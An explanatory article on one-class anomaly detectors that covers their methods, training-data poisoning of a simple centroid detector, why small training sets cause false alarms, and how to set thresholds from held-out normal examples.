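# Data poisoning and false alarms in anomaly detectors trained on small datasets

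## What does a one-class detector learn, and how can it fail?

An anomaly detector is a program that compares new data with an established pattern and raises an alarm when the data depart from it. Banks use them to check card payments, network operators to check traffic, and factories to check machine readings and photographs of finished parts. Engineers also add them to other machine-learning systems, such as those in medicine or self-driving cars, to catch inputs unlike the training data. A one-class detector is an anomaly detector that learns only from normal examples, meaning examples of behaviour that should raise no alarm.

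Anomalies are missing from the training data mostly because few have been recorded. A pump that breaks down once in ten years produces millions of normal readings and one record of a breakdown, and few owners will break a pump deliberately to collect another. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) give a further reason in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*: anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, so known anomalies seldom represent future ones. Known anomalies can improve detection considerably, but the task is still to draw a boundary around the normal data.

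Suppose normal data follow a probability density p⁺(x), which is high where normal examples are common and low where they are rare. An anomaly is a point where p⁺(x) is at most some small value τ. The ideal detector accepts the smallest region that holds a share 1 − α of normal data. For a single measurement that follows the standard bell curve, with α = 0.05, that region runs from −1.96 to 1.96. The other 5% of normal measurements raise alarms, so α is a false-alarm rate the designer accepts in advance.

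Outside a few textbook cases, p⁺ is unknown, so the detector has to estimate the region from n training examples. This can work only if normal data occupy a small part of the space of possible data, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. Estimating the whole density takes more examples than finding one boundary, so many methods estimate the boundary directly.

### Verified and unverified training data

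In the clean case, someone has verified that every training example is normal. Ruff and colleagues consider this rather rare in practice. Far more often, an engineer records a system for a while and assumes that nearly all of the data are normal. The training data then come from a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the share of contamination. Contamination can happen without an attacker, for example when a machine has already begun to wear while its owner is recording the "healthy" baseline. As η increases, the learned boundary shifts to include more of the anomalies.

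### The simplest detector

The centroid detector is an example of all this that needs only basic arithmetic. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe it as a very simple method widely used in computer security. It computes the mean c of the training points, scores a new point x by its distance from that mean, ||x − c||, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a radius r.

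Suppose a pump gives six readings, each pairing a temperature with a vibration level on comparable scales: (3, 3), (5, 3), (3, 5), (5, 5), (4, 6) and (4, 2). The temperatures sum to 24, as do the vibration levels, so the mean is c = (4, 4). Four readings lie √2 ≈ 1.41 from the mean and the other two lie 2 away. An engineer sets r = 2, the smallest radius that accepts all six.

A new reading of (6.5, 4) from a failing bearing scores 2.5 and correctly raises an alarm. Another, (5.5, 5.5), comes from a healthy pump on a hot day. It scores 2.12 and raises a false alarm, because none of the six training readings happened to be taken on a hot day.

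If a faulty sensor or an attacker adds a seventh reading, (11, 4), to the training set, the mean moves to (5, 4). With the radius still at 2, the scores change as follows.

| Reading | Source | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | training | 1.41 | 2.24, alarm |
| (5, 3) | training | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| (3, 5) | training | 1.41 | 2.24, alarm |
| (5, 5) | training | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| (4, 6) | training | 2.00 | 2.24, alarm |
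| (4, 2) | training | 2.00 | 2.24, alarm |
| (5.5, 5.5) | healthy, hot day | 2.12, alarm | 1.58 |
| (6.5, 4) | failing bearing | 2.50, alarm | 1.50 |

One bad point has made the detector accept the failing bearing and reject four of the six readings it started from. If the engineer had reset the radius to cover all seven training points, r would have grown to 6 and the detector would have accepted everything in the table. Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed in their model because operators usually tune it by hand after investigating false alarms, and because an automatic update rule would let an attacker poison it too.

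### Other ways to define normal

A ball around the mean is a crude shape, so detectors usually use a kernel. This function measures the similarity of two points as if a mapping φ had first placed them in a space with many more dimensions. A ball in that space can correspond to a curved region in the original one, or even to several separate regions. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) sorts most detectors into density models, one-class classifiers and methods that reconstruct their input.

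Support vector data description (SVDD) also uses a ball, but chooses its centre a and radius R together. It minimises R² + C·Σξᵢ subject to ||φ(xᵢ) − a||² ≤ R² + ξᵢ, where ξᵢ ≥ 0 measures how far training point i lies outside the ball and C sets the penalty for lying outside. SVDD treats a point as normal if it falls inside the smallest ball that holds most of the training data. The centroid detector is the extreme case in which SVDD is allowed to treat every training point as an outlier and all of them have equal weight in determining the centre.

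The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) replaces the ball with a flat boundary in the kernel's space, placed as far from the origin as possible while keeping most training points on the far side. It minimises ½||w||² + (1/νn)·Σξᵢ − ρ subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0, where w gives the boundary's direction and ρ its offset. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, caps the share of training points that may fall outside, so with n = 100 and ν = 0.05, at most five can. New normal points can fall outside much more often, because the cap applies only to the points used to fit the boundary, so ν is not a false-alarm rate.

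Nearest-neighbour methods don't fit an overall shape to the training data. *Anomaly Detection*, by Irofti, Pătrașcu and Rusu, describes a version that scores x by its distance to its k-th nearest training example. With k = 1 and the six pump readings, the hot day scores 0.71 and the failing bearing 1.80, a clearer separation than the centroid gave. The stray point at (11, 4) changes neither score, but a single training example planted at the failing bearing's position, (6.5, 4), reduces the bearing's score to zero.

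Distance alone is misleading when normal data are dense in some places and sparse in others, because a gap that is ordinary in a sparse region would be unusual in a dense one. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) addresses this with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 means the two densities are similar, and a much higher value means the point is isolated compared with its neighbours.

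Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, tried to isolate anomalies instead of profiling normal points. Their algorithm splits the data at a random value of a random feature, and repeats this until each point is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. Points that are few and different tend to be isolated after few splits. A point x with average path length E(h(x)) over many such trees gets the score 2^(−E(h(x))/c(n)), where c(n), unrelated to the centroid c, is the expected average path length in a sample of n points. An average path length equal to c(n) gives a score of 0.5, and a very short one gives a score close to 1.

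Autoencoders are neural networks that compress an input to a few numbers and then try to rebuild it. Training makes the rebuilding error small on normal data, and the error on a new input serves as its anomaly score. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same with a linear projection instead of a network. Both methods treat whatever they can rebuild as normal. Ruff and colleagues point out that some anomalies happen to lie on the structure the model has learned, so the model rebuilds them well and gives them low anomaly scores.

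### Two error rates and a threshold

Each of these methods gives an example a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of new normal examples that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of anomalies that do not. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but increases the miss rate.

*Machine learning approaches for automatic cleaning of investigative drilling data* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tests detection rules on 190 readings from one borehole. The team labelled 162 readings as normal and 28 as anomalies, which came from events such as adding a drill rod. A rule that flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean missed 15 of the 28 anomalies (54%) but flagged no normal readings. A stricter rule, which sets its limits from the middle half of the data, found all 28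 anomalies but also flagged 34 normal readings (21%). When the team first used PCA to reduce the four measurements to one, the stricter rule missed 11 anomalies (39%) and flagged 3 normal readings (2%).

Much of the gap arose because the standard deviation was inflated, largely by the anomalies it was meant to help detect, some of them close to zero. Percussion pressure had a mean of 22.51 bar and a standard deviation of 4.25 bar, so the three-deviation rule accepted anything from about 9.8 to 35.3 bar, although half of all the readings lay between 23.64 and 23.78 bar. The stricter rule accepted only 23.44 to 23.98 bar, but it also rejected normal variation caused by changes in the rock. Huang and colleagues tested each rule on the same readings they had used to compute it, so these percentages describe the cleaning of one dataset and do not predict the rates at the next borehole.

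Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC is a fair measure of how well the scores rank the data, but it doesn't determine the rate of false alarms or missed anomalies at a given threshold.

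A test set of 100 normal examples and 10 anomalies contains 1,000 pairs of one normal example and one anomaly. Detector A scores one normal example above all ten anomalies and ranks every other pair correctly. Detector B scores nine anomalies above all the normal examples and the tenth below ten of them. Each detector ranks 10 pairs wrongly, so both have an AUROC of 0.99. An operator who must catch every anomaly will have 1 false alarm with A and 10 with B. An operator who can tolerate no false alarms will catch no anomalies with A and nine with B.

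A detector can also rank examples well but raise too many false alarms in use. If a new sensor adds the same amount to every score, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold chosen beforehand may now flag every normal example. Operators have to set the threshold from the scores of normal data, and the number of scores they need depends on the false-alarm rate they want to promise.

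### What an attacker can do

The errors described so far can occur without an attacker. Kloft and Laskov classify deliberate attacks by when they take place and which type of error they increase, following a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues published in 2006.

| Aim | Attack during training | Attack during use |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: more misses | Poisoning that moves the boundary until it takes in a chosen attack | Mimicry: disguising malicious data as normal data |
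| Availability: more false alarms | Poisoning that moves the boundary off normal data | "Red herrings": junk that sets off alarms until the operator turns the detector off |

Unlike mimicry and red herrings, poisoning changes what the detector has learned. The change lasts until retraining removes the planted data or the data ages out.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the training data. With write access they can alter or delete stored examples, while with append access, which is much easier to get, they can only add new ones. Even if a web server's owner guards the stored data well, anyone can send the server requests, and those requests may become training data. Detectors often have to keep learning from new traffic because network traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use.

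A common precaution is to learn only from data that the current detector accepts. The pump detector would then have rejected the reading at (11, 4), which scored 7. But an attacker who wants the failing bearing to pass can plant readings within the radius. A reading at (6, 4) scores exactly 2, so it is accepted and moves the mean to (4.29, 4). A second at (6.28, 4) is also accepted and moves the mean to about (4.54, 4). The failing bearing then scores 1.96 and raises no alarm. Kloft and Laskov worked out how far an attacker who controls only part of the data can move the mean this way.

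The saboteur in this example knew the mean and the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume their attacker knows them too, following the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. They add that an outsider who can watch the protected application's traffic sees roughly the data that the detector trains on, and can rebuild the model from it. This assumption seems reasonable for a network service, but it is more pessimistic for a sensor on a closed factory line, where an attacker may have to guess the model.

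### Two failures that pull against each other

A one-class detector can flag what it should accept because its training set is too small to show the range of normal behaviour. It can also accept what it should flag because someone has poisoned the training set. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Ruff and colleagues observe that a tighter boundary generally resists contamination better but often produces more false alarms.

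Widening the pump detector's radius from 2 to 2.2 ends the false alarm on the hot day, which scored 2.12, and the failing bearing at 2.5 still sets off the alarm. But the saboteur now needs only one planted reading instead of two. A reading at (6.2, 4) falls within the radius, moves the mean to (4.31, 4), and lowers the bearing's score to 2.19, just inside the new radius. Gathering more normal readings would reduce false alarms without widening the radius, but if those readings come unchecked from the running pump, the saboteur can supply some of them.

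## Why do small training sets cause false alarms?

The pump detector accepted all six readings that set its radius, then raised a false alarm on the first hot day. Four mechanisms produce false alarms of this kind: training points score lower than new normal points, the sample leaves out some kinds of normal behaviour, there are few examples relative to the number of features, and the engineer has too little evidence to choose good settings. These mechanisms often occur together, but their effects differ in size and need different fixes.

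### Training points get flattering scores

Testing the pump detector on the readings that set its radius can't reveal any false alarms. A fairer test, called leave-one-out, removes one reading, refits the mean and radius to the other five, and scores the removed reading. Without (4, 6), the mean moves to (4, 3.6) and the radius shrinks to 1.72, so the reading at (4, 6) scores 2.4 and raises a false alarm. The same happens to (4, 2), while each of the other four readings passes when left out. The leave-one-out false-alarm rate is therefore 2 in 6, or 33%.

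Six readings give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, but the method is sound. Each detector scores a reading it was not fitted to, so, averaged over many training sets, the leave-one-out rate equals the average false-alarm rate of a detector fitted to n − 1 examples.

The gap between the false alarm rates on training readings and new readings grows when a detector sets many limits. Suppose a machine has ten independent sensors, and a detector stores the lowest and highest value of each over 60 normal readings. A new normal reading falls outside the range of any one sensor with probability 2/61, because each of the 61 readings is equally likely to have the lowest value, and equally likely to have the highest. It stays inside all ten ranges with probability (59/61)^10 ≈ 72%. So 28% of new normal readings raise false alarms, while none of the 60 training readings do. With 600 training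 readings, the false alarm rate on new readings drops to 3.3%.

The one-class SVM's parameter ν limits the share of training points that fall outside the boundary, but not the rate of false alarms on new points. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) set out to find a simple region that a new point falls outside with a probability chosen in advance. Their solution is a weighted sum of the n training points, w = Σλᵢφ(xᵢ), in which the weights λᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(νn). Every training point outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most νn points can lie outside. The limit on each weight also means that at least νn points must have a weight above zero. These points are the support vectors, which determine the boundary.

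With n = 60 and ν = 0.05, at least three training points are support vectors. There can be many more, and their number matters for new data. If the maximum weight stays the same, removing a point of zero weight doesn't move the boundary, and the removed point is still accepted. Only a support vector can therefore raise an alarm when left out, so the leave-one-out false-alarm rate is at most the number of support vectors divided by n. With 20 support vectors among 60 points, that rate could be as high as 33%, even though ν is 5%.

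This is an upper limit, and the actual rate may be well below it, since the detector will still accept some support vectors as normal when they are left out of training. As n grows with the kernel held fixed, the share of support vectors approaches ν for continuous data and the usual smooth kernels, so ν controls the false-alarm rate in large samples. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore had good reason to describe their aim in terms of new points, but an engineer with 60 examples can't assume that the aim has been met.

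The argument also applies to SVDD, which Tax and Duin (2004) present in *Support Vector Data Description*. Without a kernel, the smallest circle around 60 pump readings is determined by two or three of them, so its leave-one-out false alarm rate is at most 3 in 60, or 5%. With a kernel, the ball is in a higher-dimensional space and may be determined by dozens of the readings, which raises that limit.

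*How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) tests image detectors on MVTec, a standard collection of photographs of manufactured items. It sets one kind of threshold using the same few normal images that the detector is given as examples of a new item. With four such images and a target false-alarm rate of 20%, the actual rate was 34.1%. However, the researchers had added noise to the test photographs, which probably accounts for part of the 14-point gap.

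### Normal behaviour missing from the sample

A healthy pump may run in several states, and a small training set can miss one of them. Suppose the pump spends 2% of its time in a cleaning cycle, and the engineer trains the detector on 50 independent readings. The chance that none of them comes from the cleaning cycle is 0.98^50 ≈ 36%. If the training set misses the cycle, every cleaning reading will raise an alarm unless it falls inside the boundary drawn around the other states. At one reading a minute, that is about 29 false alarms a day until someone refits the detector with cleaning data included. Reducing the chance of missing this state to 5% would take 149 independent readings.

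Training readings are often not independent. Fifty readings from one afternoon share the same weather, operator and batch of material, so they count as only one observation of those conditions. Taking a reading every second instead of every minute makes the training set 60 times larger, but it doesn't cover any more seasons.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many rare states make up normal behaviour. Suppose a machine spends 20% of its time in unusual but healthy states. If there are ten such states at 2% each, a training sample of 50 readings will miss 3.6 of them on average, and those states will make up 7.3% of future readings. If there are a hundred states at 0.2% each, the sample will miss about 90 of them, and they will make up 18% of future readings. The second machine is harder to monitor, even though each missing state would cause few false alarms by itself.

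The engineer doesn't know these frequencies, but can use the training set to estimate the probability that the next example belongs to an unseen kind. To calculate the Good–Turing estimate, the engineer sorts the n examples into kinds of behaviour and counts the kinds that occur exactly once. If there are N₁ of these, the estimated probability is N₁/n. For example, if three of the pump's states appear only once among 50 readings, the estimate is 3/50, or 6%.

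The leave-one-out argument applies here too. A removed example is new relative to the remaining ones exactly when it was the only one of its kind, and N₁/n is the fraction of the n examples for which this is true. If kind j has probability pⱼ, the expected value of N₁/n is Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(n−1), which is also the expected share of behaviour still unseen after n − 1 draws.

The estimate is crude in a small sample. A count of three varies by about √3 ≈ 1.7 from one sample to the next, so 6% could easily have been 3% or 10%. If every observed state appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, but 50 readings are too few to justify that conclusion. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind, which is easy to decide for the labelled states of a pump but much harder for photographs or network traffic.

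Training on a wider sample of ordinary behaviour can reduce false alarms. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) examines a neural network that identifies visits to monitored websites from traffic on Tor, a network that hides its users' destinations. A false alarm occurs when the neural network misclassifies a visit to another site as a visit to a monitored one. The researchers increased the number of background visits in the training set from 2,000 to 20,000, which reduced the false-alarm rate from about 0.8% to 0.2% at the same 90% detection rate.

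If there are 100 background visits for every monitored one, that improvement raises the share of correct alarms from 53% to 80%. The network also trained on examples of the monitored sites, so it is not a one-class detector, and the size of the gain may not carry over to one. Still, ten times as much background data cut false alarms only to about a quarter of their previous level, as one would expect if much ordinary browsing goes to sites that each appear rarely.

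### Many features and few examples

Even when the sample covers every kind of normal behaviour, a detector with many features has to estimate how those features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, a common anomaly score, measures how far a point x lies from the mean, c, in units of the training data's spread in that direction. Its square is D² = (x − c)ᵀS⁻¹(x − c), where S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together.

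For Gaussian data, meaning data that follow the bell curve in every direction, D² would have a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom if the true mean and covariance were known. With d = 10 features, the textbook threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 18.31. But the engineer has only estimates of the mean and covariance, and for a new normal point

D² ~ [d(n² − 1) / (n(n − d))] × F(d, n − d),

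where F(d, n − d) is the F distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent estimates of the same variance. The formula takes S with the usual divisor, n − 1.

For n = 30, the factor multiplying the F variable is 8,990/600 ≈ 14.98. A new normal reading exceeds the threshold when an F(10, 20) variable exceeds 18.31/14.98 ≈ 1.22, which has a probability of 33.6%. About one in three normal readings therefore raises an alarm, although the threshold was meant to flag only one in twenty. The table gives the same calculation for other training set sizes.

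| Training examples (n), with 10 features | False-alarm rate at the 5% textbook threshold |
|---|---|
| 20 | 55% |
| 30 | 34% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 300 | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% |

These rates are averages over many possible training sets, so a particular set of 30 examples may give a higher or lower rate. The false alarms come from using the inverse covariance matrix, S⁻¹, which in effect divides by the spread of the training data in each direction. With ten features, the covariance matrix has 55 separate entries to estimate, and with only 30 examples some directions will by chance show less variation than they really have. Dividing by a spread that is too small makes ordinary new points look distant. When n is no larger than d, the training points have no spread in some directions, and S has no inverse.

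The engineer would not notice the problem by testing the detector on its training data. D² should average 10. It averages 9.7 for the 30 training points but 16.6 for new normal points. On average, only 0.8% of training points exceed 18.31, or about one point in every four training sets of 30. Most engineers who ran this check would see no alarms and would deploy a detector that rejects a third of new normal points.

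The formula also gives a corrected threshold of 35.2, which brings the average false-alarm rate back to 5% for n = 30 if the data are Gaussian. This moves the boundary from a distance of 4.3 to 5.9, so the detector now misses anomalies that lie between the two. Reducing both false alarms and missed anomalies would require more data or fewer features.

Similar corrections are possible for detectors based on neural networks. Deep SVDD replaces the kernel of SVDD with a network that learns to place normal examples close together. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) adds a statistical test that compares the flagged examples with a separate reference set of normal ones, and accounts for the detector having selected those examples because they looked suspicious. In simulations with 5, 10, 15 and 20 reference examples, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the 5% target and the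 detection rate hardly changed.

This is good evidence that it's possible to control the false-alarm rate with a small sample. But the 5 to 20 examples were a comparison group, not the network's training set, and the researchers generated the normal data themselves. In a factory, the reference examples could omit the cleaning cycle just as easily as the training examples could.

### Settings that normal data cannot choose

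The calculations so far took the detector's settings as given, but someone has to choose them, and the kernel width can matter more than anything else. A Gaussian kernel measures the similarity of points x and y as exp(−||x − y||²/2σ²), where the width σ determines how close they must be to count as similar.

If σ is much smaller than the gaps between the training points, each point resembles only itself. The one-class SVM then gives every training point the same weight, 1/n, and accepts a new point only if its similarities to the training points add up to at least 1. Every training point passes because its similarity to itself is 1, but almost every new point fails. The false-alarm rate is therefore close to 100%, even though no training point lies outside the boundary and the limit set by ν is met. A very large σ gives a smooth boundary that depends on few training points and encloses more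 empty space, where anomalies may lie.

Testing on held-out normal examples would immediately reveal the narrow kernel's false alarms. But it can't show when a kernel is too wide, because it measures only false alarms. Choosing the setting with the fewest would favour the boundary that accepts the most, even if it accepted everything. The comparison is also unreliable when there are few held-out examples. With ten, a setting with a true false-alarm rate of 20% has an 11% chance of raising no alarm, while a setting with a rate of 5% has a 40% chance of raising at least one.

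Tax and Duin (2001) observed in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* that it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction with examples of only one class. To make up for the missing anomalies, their method scatters artificial outliers evenly through a ball around the data and counts how many the detector accepts. That count estimates the volume inside the boundary, and the engineer can look for settings that keep both this volume and the number of rejected normal points small.

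Using evenly scattered artificial outliers to choose a boundary works best with few features. In ten dimensions, a ball with half the radius of another has only 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, of its volume. If 10,000 artificial outliers were scattered evenly through the larger ball, about ten would land in the smaller one, too few to distinguish one good boundary from another. Real anomalies may also cluster where few artificial outliers land, so a boundary that encloses a small volume may still miss many of them.

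A few real anomalies might solve the problem. *Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification* (Raitoharju, 2025) measured how much they help on 14 small tasks with 35 to 157 normal training examples each. The standard one-class SVM used the anomalies only to choose among five kernel widths and four values of ν. Its G-mean, the square root of (1 − false-alarm rate) × (1 − miss rate), averaged 73.7% with five anomalies and 75.9% with all the available ones.

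On these averages, tuning with five anomalies works nearly as well as tuning with a large collection, so the problem looks less serious than the kernel example suggests. But every run had at least five, so the experiment doesn't show how well tuning works with none. The average also hides some wide differences. In one task, "bad" radar returns served as the normal data, with 88 training examples. The one-class detector's G-mean was 25.3 with five anomalies and 32.4 with ten, and no setting on the list made it perform well. An ordinary two-class SVM trained with the same ten anomalies reached 75.4.

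Training with the anomalies is less straightforward than tuning with them. One version of SVDD uses known anomalies to tighten the boundary, but according to Raitoharju, its inventors concluded that it often did worse than training on normal examples alone. Raitoharju's method uses the anomalies to reshape the kernel, and with only five of them it raised the G-mean on the radar task from 25.3 to 65.7.

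Autoencoders pose the same problem in another form, because someone has to choose how many numbers the network keeps when it compresses its input. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) analyse the errors caused by keeping too many or too few. If normal data lie along two crossing lines on a sheet of paper, a linear autoencoder that keeps two numbers can rebuild any point on the sheet, including anomalies between the lines. One that keeps a single number can follow only one direction, so it rebuilds at least one of the lines badly and raises false alarms on healthy data. More training examples won't help, because neither autoencoder can represent only the two lines. Yamaç and colleagues argue that the network has to be nonlinear and that its training needs some signal to separate normal data from everything around them. They create this signal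 by artificially disturbing normal examples.

Published comparisons can make tuning look easier than it will be in practice. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) describes simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 training examples and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Faulty examples make up 0.5% of each training set, so the smallest contains about five, and the detectors receive the labels as well as separate validation data for tuning. This is a reasonable way to measure each method's best performance, but an owner whose machine has never failed has no labeled faults to use for tuning.

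### Simpler models and pretrained features

Using a smaller model can reduce false alarms when the dataset is small. With 30 training examples and the textbook 5% threshold, cutting the Mahalanobis detector from ten features to two lowers its false-alarm rate from 34% to 7.8%. A simple boundary also depends on fewer training points, which narrows the gap between scores on training data and new data, and it has fewer settings to choose. However, the detector will miss any anomaly that shows up only in the eight discarded features.

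Pretrained features can keep more of that information. A network trained on a large general collection of images or recordings turns each new example into useful measurements, so the small training set only has to show which values are normal. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) applies this idea to time series, such as machine readings, using three large pretrained models. One to three normal samples improved detection substantially over the unadapted models. Adding more than five to ten samples brought little further improvement, and the researchers recommend five as the default.

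They explain that a few samples reveal the main directions in which normal data vary, and that further samples add only small refinements. This fits the Mahalanobis calculation, where estimating too many directions at once caused the problem. Pretraining can also make settings easier to choose, because developers can tune them on other datasets that contain anomalies, as long as the new data resemble those datasets. Detectors tend to score their training examples as more normal than new ones, and pretraining reduces this bias only to the extent that it leaves less to fit. If a pretrained network outputs several hundred numbers per example, the covariance problem returns unless the detector reduces how many it uses or switches to a simpler distance.

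*Normality Constraint Learning* measured detection performance, which doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* reports that in image inspection, the false-alarm rate at the same threshold can differ substantially between products, even when the detector ranks defects well. Setting the threshold requires normal examples, however good the features are.

Neither reply helps much with behaviour that the sample never included. Pretrained features can help when the unseen state differs only in ways the network has learned to ignore, such as the lighting in a photograph. But a cleaning cycle changes the pump's temperature and vibration, which the detector has to monitor. If a state occurs 2% of the time, five independent samples have about a 90% chance of missing it, and the omission may barely affect the benchmark average because the state accounts for so few of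 the test readings.

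## How many normal examples does a promised false-alarm rate require?

Suppose a detector monitors 10,000 events a day, of which one is a true anomaly. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each true one, because the rate applies to the 9,999 normal events.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. He imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The share of records that belong to an intrusion, π, is then 20 in a million. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

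π(1 − miss rate) / [π(1 − miss rate) + (1 − π)(false-alarm rate)].

With no misses and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are genuine. If the detector misses 30% of the intrusive records, the share falls only to 58%. With no misses but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% are genuine. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can achieve, and he expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them.

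Some evidence for that expectation comes from another field, anaesthesia. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg, 2021) cites a survey that included 460 anaesthetists who had deliberately switched off an alarm, 68% of whom gave too many false alarms as a reason.

Axelsson acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions. Where anomalies are common, a much higher false-alarm rate is acceptable. If 10 of the 200 parts that a factory inspects each day are defective, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms a day, roughly one for each defect. A network monitor may need a false-alarm rate thousands of times lower.

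### From an alarm budget to a threshold

Operators can choose a threshold based on the number of alarms they have time to investigate, and *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) shows how. Each detector gives every event a p-value, the probability of an event at least as unlikely under the detector's model of normal data. If the model is right, flagging every event with a p-value of β or less produces, on average, at most β alarms per event.

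They tried this on about 2,500 detectors, which produced some two million scores in five hours. At that rate, limiting alarms to ten an hour requires β = 0.0025%. The same threshold rule works for every detector, however different, because a p-value means the same thing in all of them.

The method depends on the model being right. Bridges and colleagues therefore treat more alarms than the budget allows as a sign that the model no longer fits and needs refitting. With a small training set, the model may be wrong from the start, as it was for the Mahalanobis detector fitted to 30 examples. It is safer to set the threshold from the detector's scores on normal examples left out of training.

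### Using the highest held-out score

Suppose an engineer fits a detector and then scores m new normal examples, called the calibration set. The simplest threshold is the highest of these scores. The true false-alarm rate is then the share of all future normal examples that would score above this threshold.

To find how large that share could be, choose any rate a and let t be the score that a share a of normal examples exceed. The true false-alarm rate is above a only if all m calibration scores fell below t. Each score does so with probability 1 − a, so for independent examples with continuous scores

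P(false-alarm rate > a) = (1 − a)^m.

This is the Beta(1, m) distribution. The result is distribution-free, meaning it holds whatever the shape of the score distribution and however good the detector is.

With m = 20 normal examples, the false-alarm rate averages 1/21, or 4.8%, which is below a 5% target, but any one detector has a 0.95^20 ≈ 36% chance of exceeding that target. With 95% confidence, its rate is at most 13.9%.

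Setting (1 − a)^m equal to δ gives the smallest rate that the engineer can promise with confidence 1 − δ:

α = 1 − δ^(1/m), or equivalently m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

Promising a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 normal examples, and promising 1% requires 299. For low rates, the number is close to 3 divided by the promised rate, so Axelsson's 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000. Raising the confidence takes comparatively few extra examples. For a 5% rate, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the requirement from 59 examples to 90.

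If the threshold is the highest score among the normal examples in the calibration set, the detector will miss any anomaly that scores lower. With 59 examples, the true false-alarm rate averages 1.7%, about a third of the promised limit, so the threshold is usually higher than it needs to be. A single extreme reading, whether accidental or planted by an attacker, can also raise it.

With more examples, the engineer can set the threshold at a lower score. If the threshold is the k-th highest of m scores, the false-alarm rate follows Beta(k, m + 1 − k), whose mean is k/(m + 1). To keep the rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence, the engineer can use the second-highest score once m reaches 93.

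A larger calibration set also makes the threshold more predictable. Umsonst and colleagues want the false-alarm rate to be neither far above nor far below the target, because an engineer could meet an upper limit alone by setting the threshold needlessly high. Keeping the rate between 4% and 6% with 95% confidence takes 2,180 examples by their formula, compared with 59 to ensure only that it won't exceed 5%.

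### What 150 calibration images could support

Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, applied this kind of threshold to visual inspection. The main experiment used ISP-AD, a collection of factory images taken with three optical set-ups. Deng fitted each of three detectors to 300 normal images, set the threshold from 150 others, and measured the false-alarm rate on 200 more. Deng did this for three different splits of the data.

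With 150 calibration images, the lowest false-alarm rate anyone can promise with 95% confidence is 1.98%. Deng's calculations show how quickly the number of images required grows for stricter targets.

| Target false-alarm rate | Images needed for 95% confidence | Threshold with 150 images | Confidence with 150 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | ninth-highest score | 96.9% |
| 5% | 59 | third-highest score | 98.2% |
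| 2% | 149 | highest score | 95.2% |
| 1% | 299 | highest score | 77.9%, too low |
| 0.5% | 598 | highest score | 52.9%, too low |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | highest score | 13.9%, too low |

Deng set the target at 10% and therefore used the ninth-highest score as the threshold. Across the nine combinations of detector and optical set-up, the average false-alarm rate on new normal images was between 4.8% and 6.8%, close to the average of 9/151, or 6.0%, that the Beta distribution predicts. The predicted average is below the 10% target because the threshold also has to meet the confidence requirement.

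The miss rate was far less predictable. On one optical set-up, a detector using DINOv2, a pretrained image network, had an average AUROC of 0.974, which varied by only about 0.006 between splits. Yet the number of small defects it caught ranged from 15 (45.5%) to 29 (87.9%) of 33. Since the ranking hardly changed, the likely cause is the threshold, which depends on the few highest calibration scores. If many defects score close to the threshold, a small increase in it makes the detector miss many of them.

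A detector can also meet its promised false-alarm rate and still be of little use. Across the nine combinations, the average share of small defects caught ranged from 8.9% to 70.7%. Deng considers a 10% false-alarm rate suitable for a benchmark or for a first screening that people then review, but not for production in general.

Deng also tested two detectors on a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, using three splits for each detector. One of the six false-alarm rates exceeded the 10% target, with 97 alarms on 786 normal images, or 12.3%. Each calibration set has a calculated 3.1% chance of producing a rate above 10%, so one failure in six is not very surprising.

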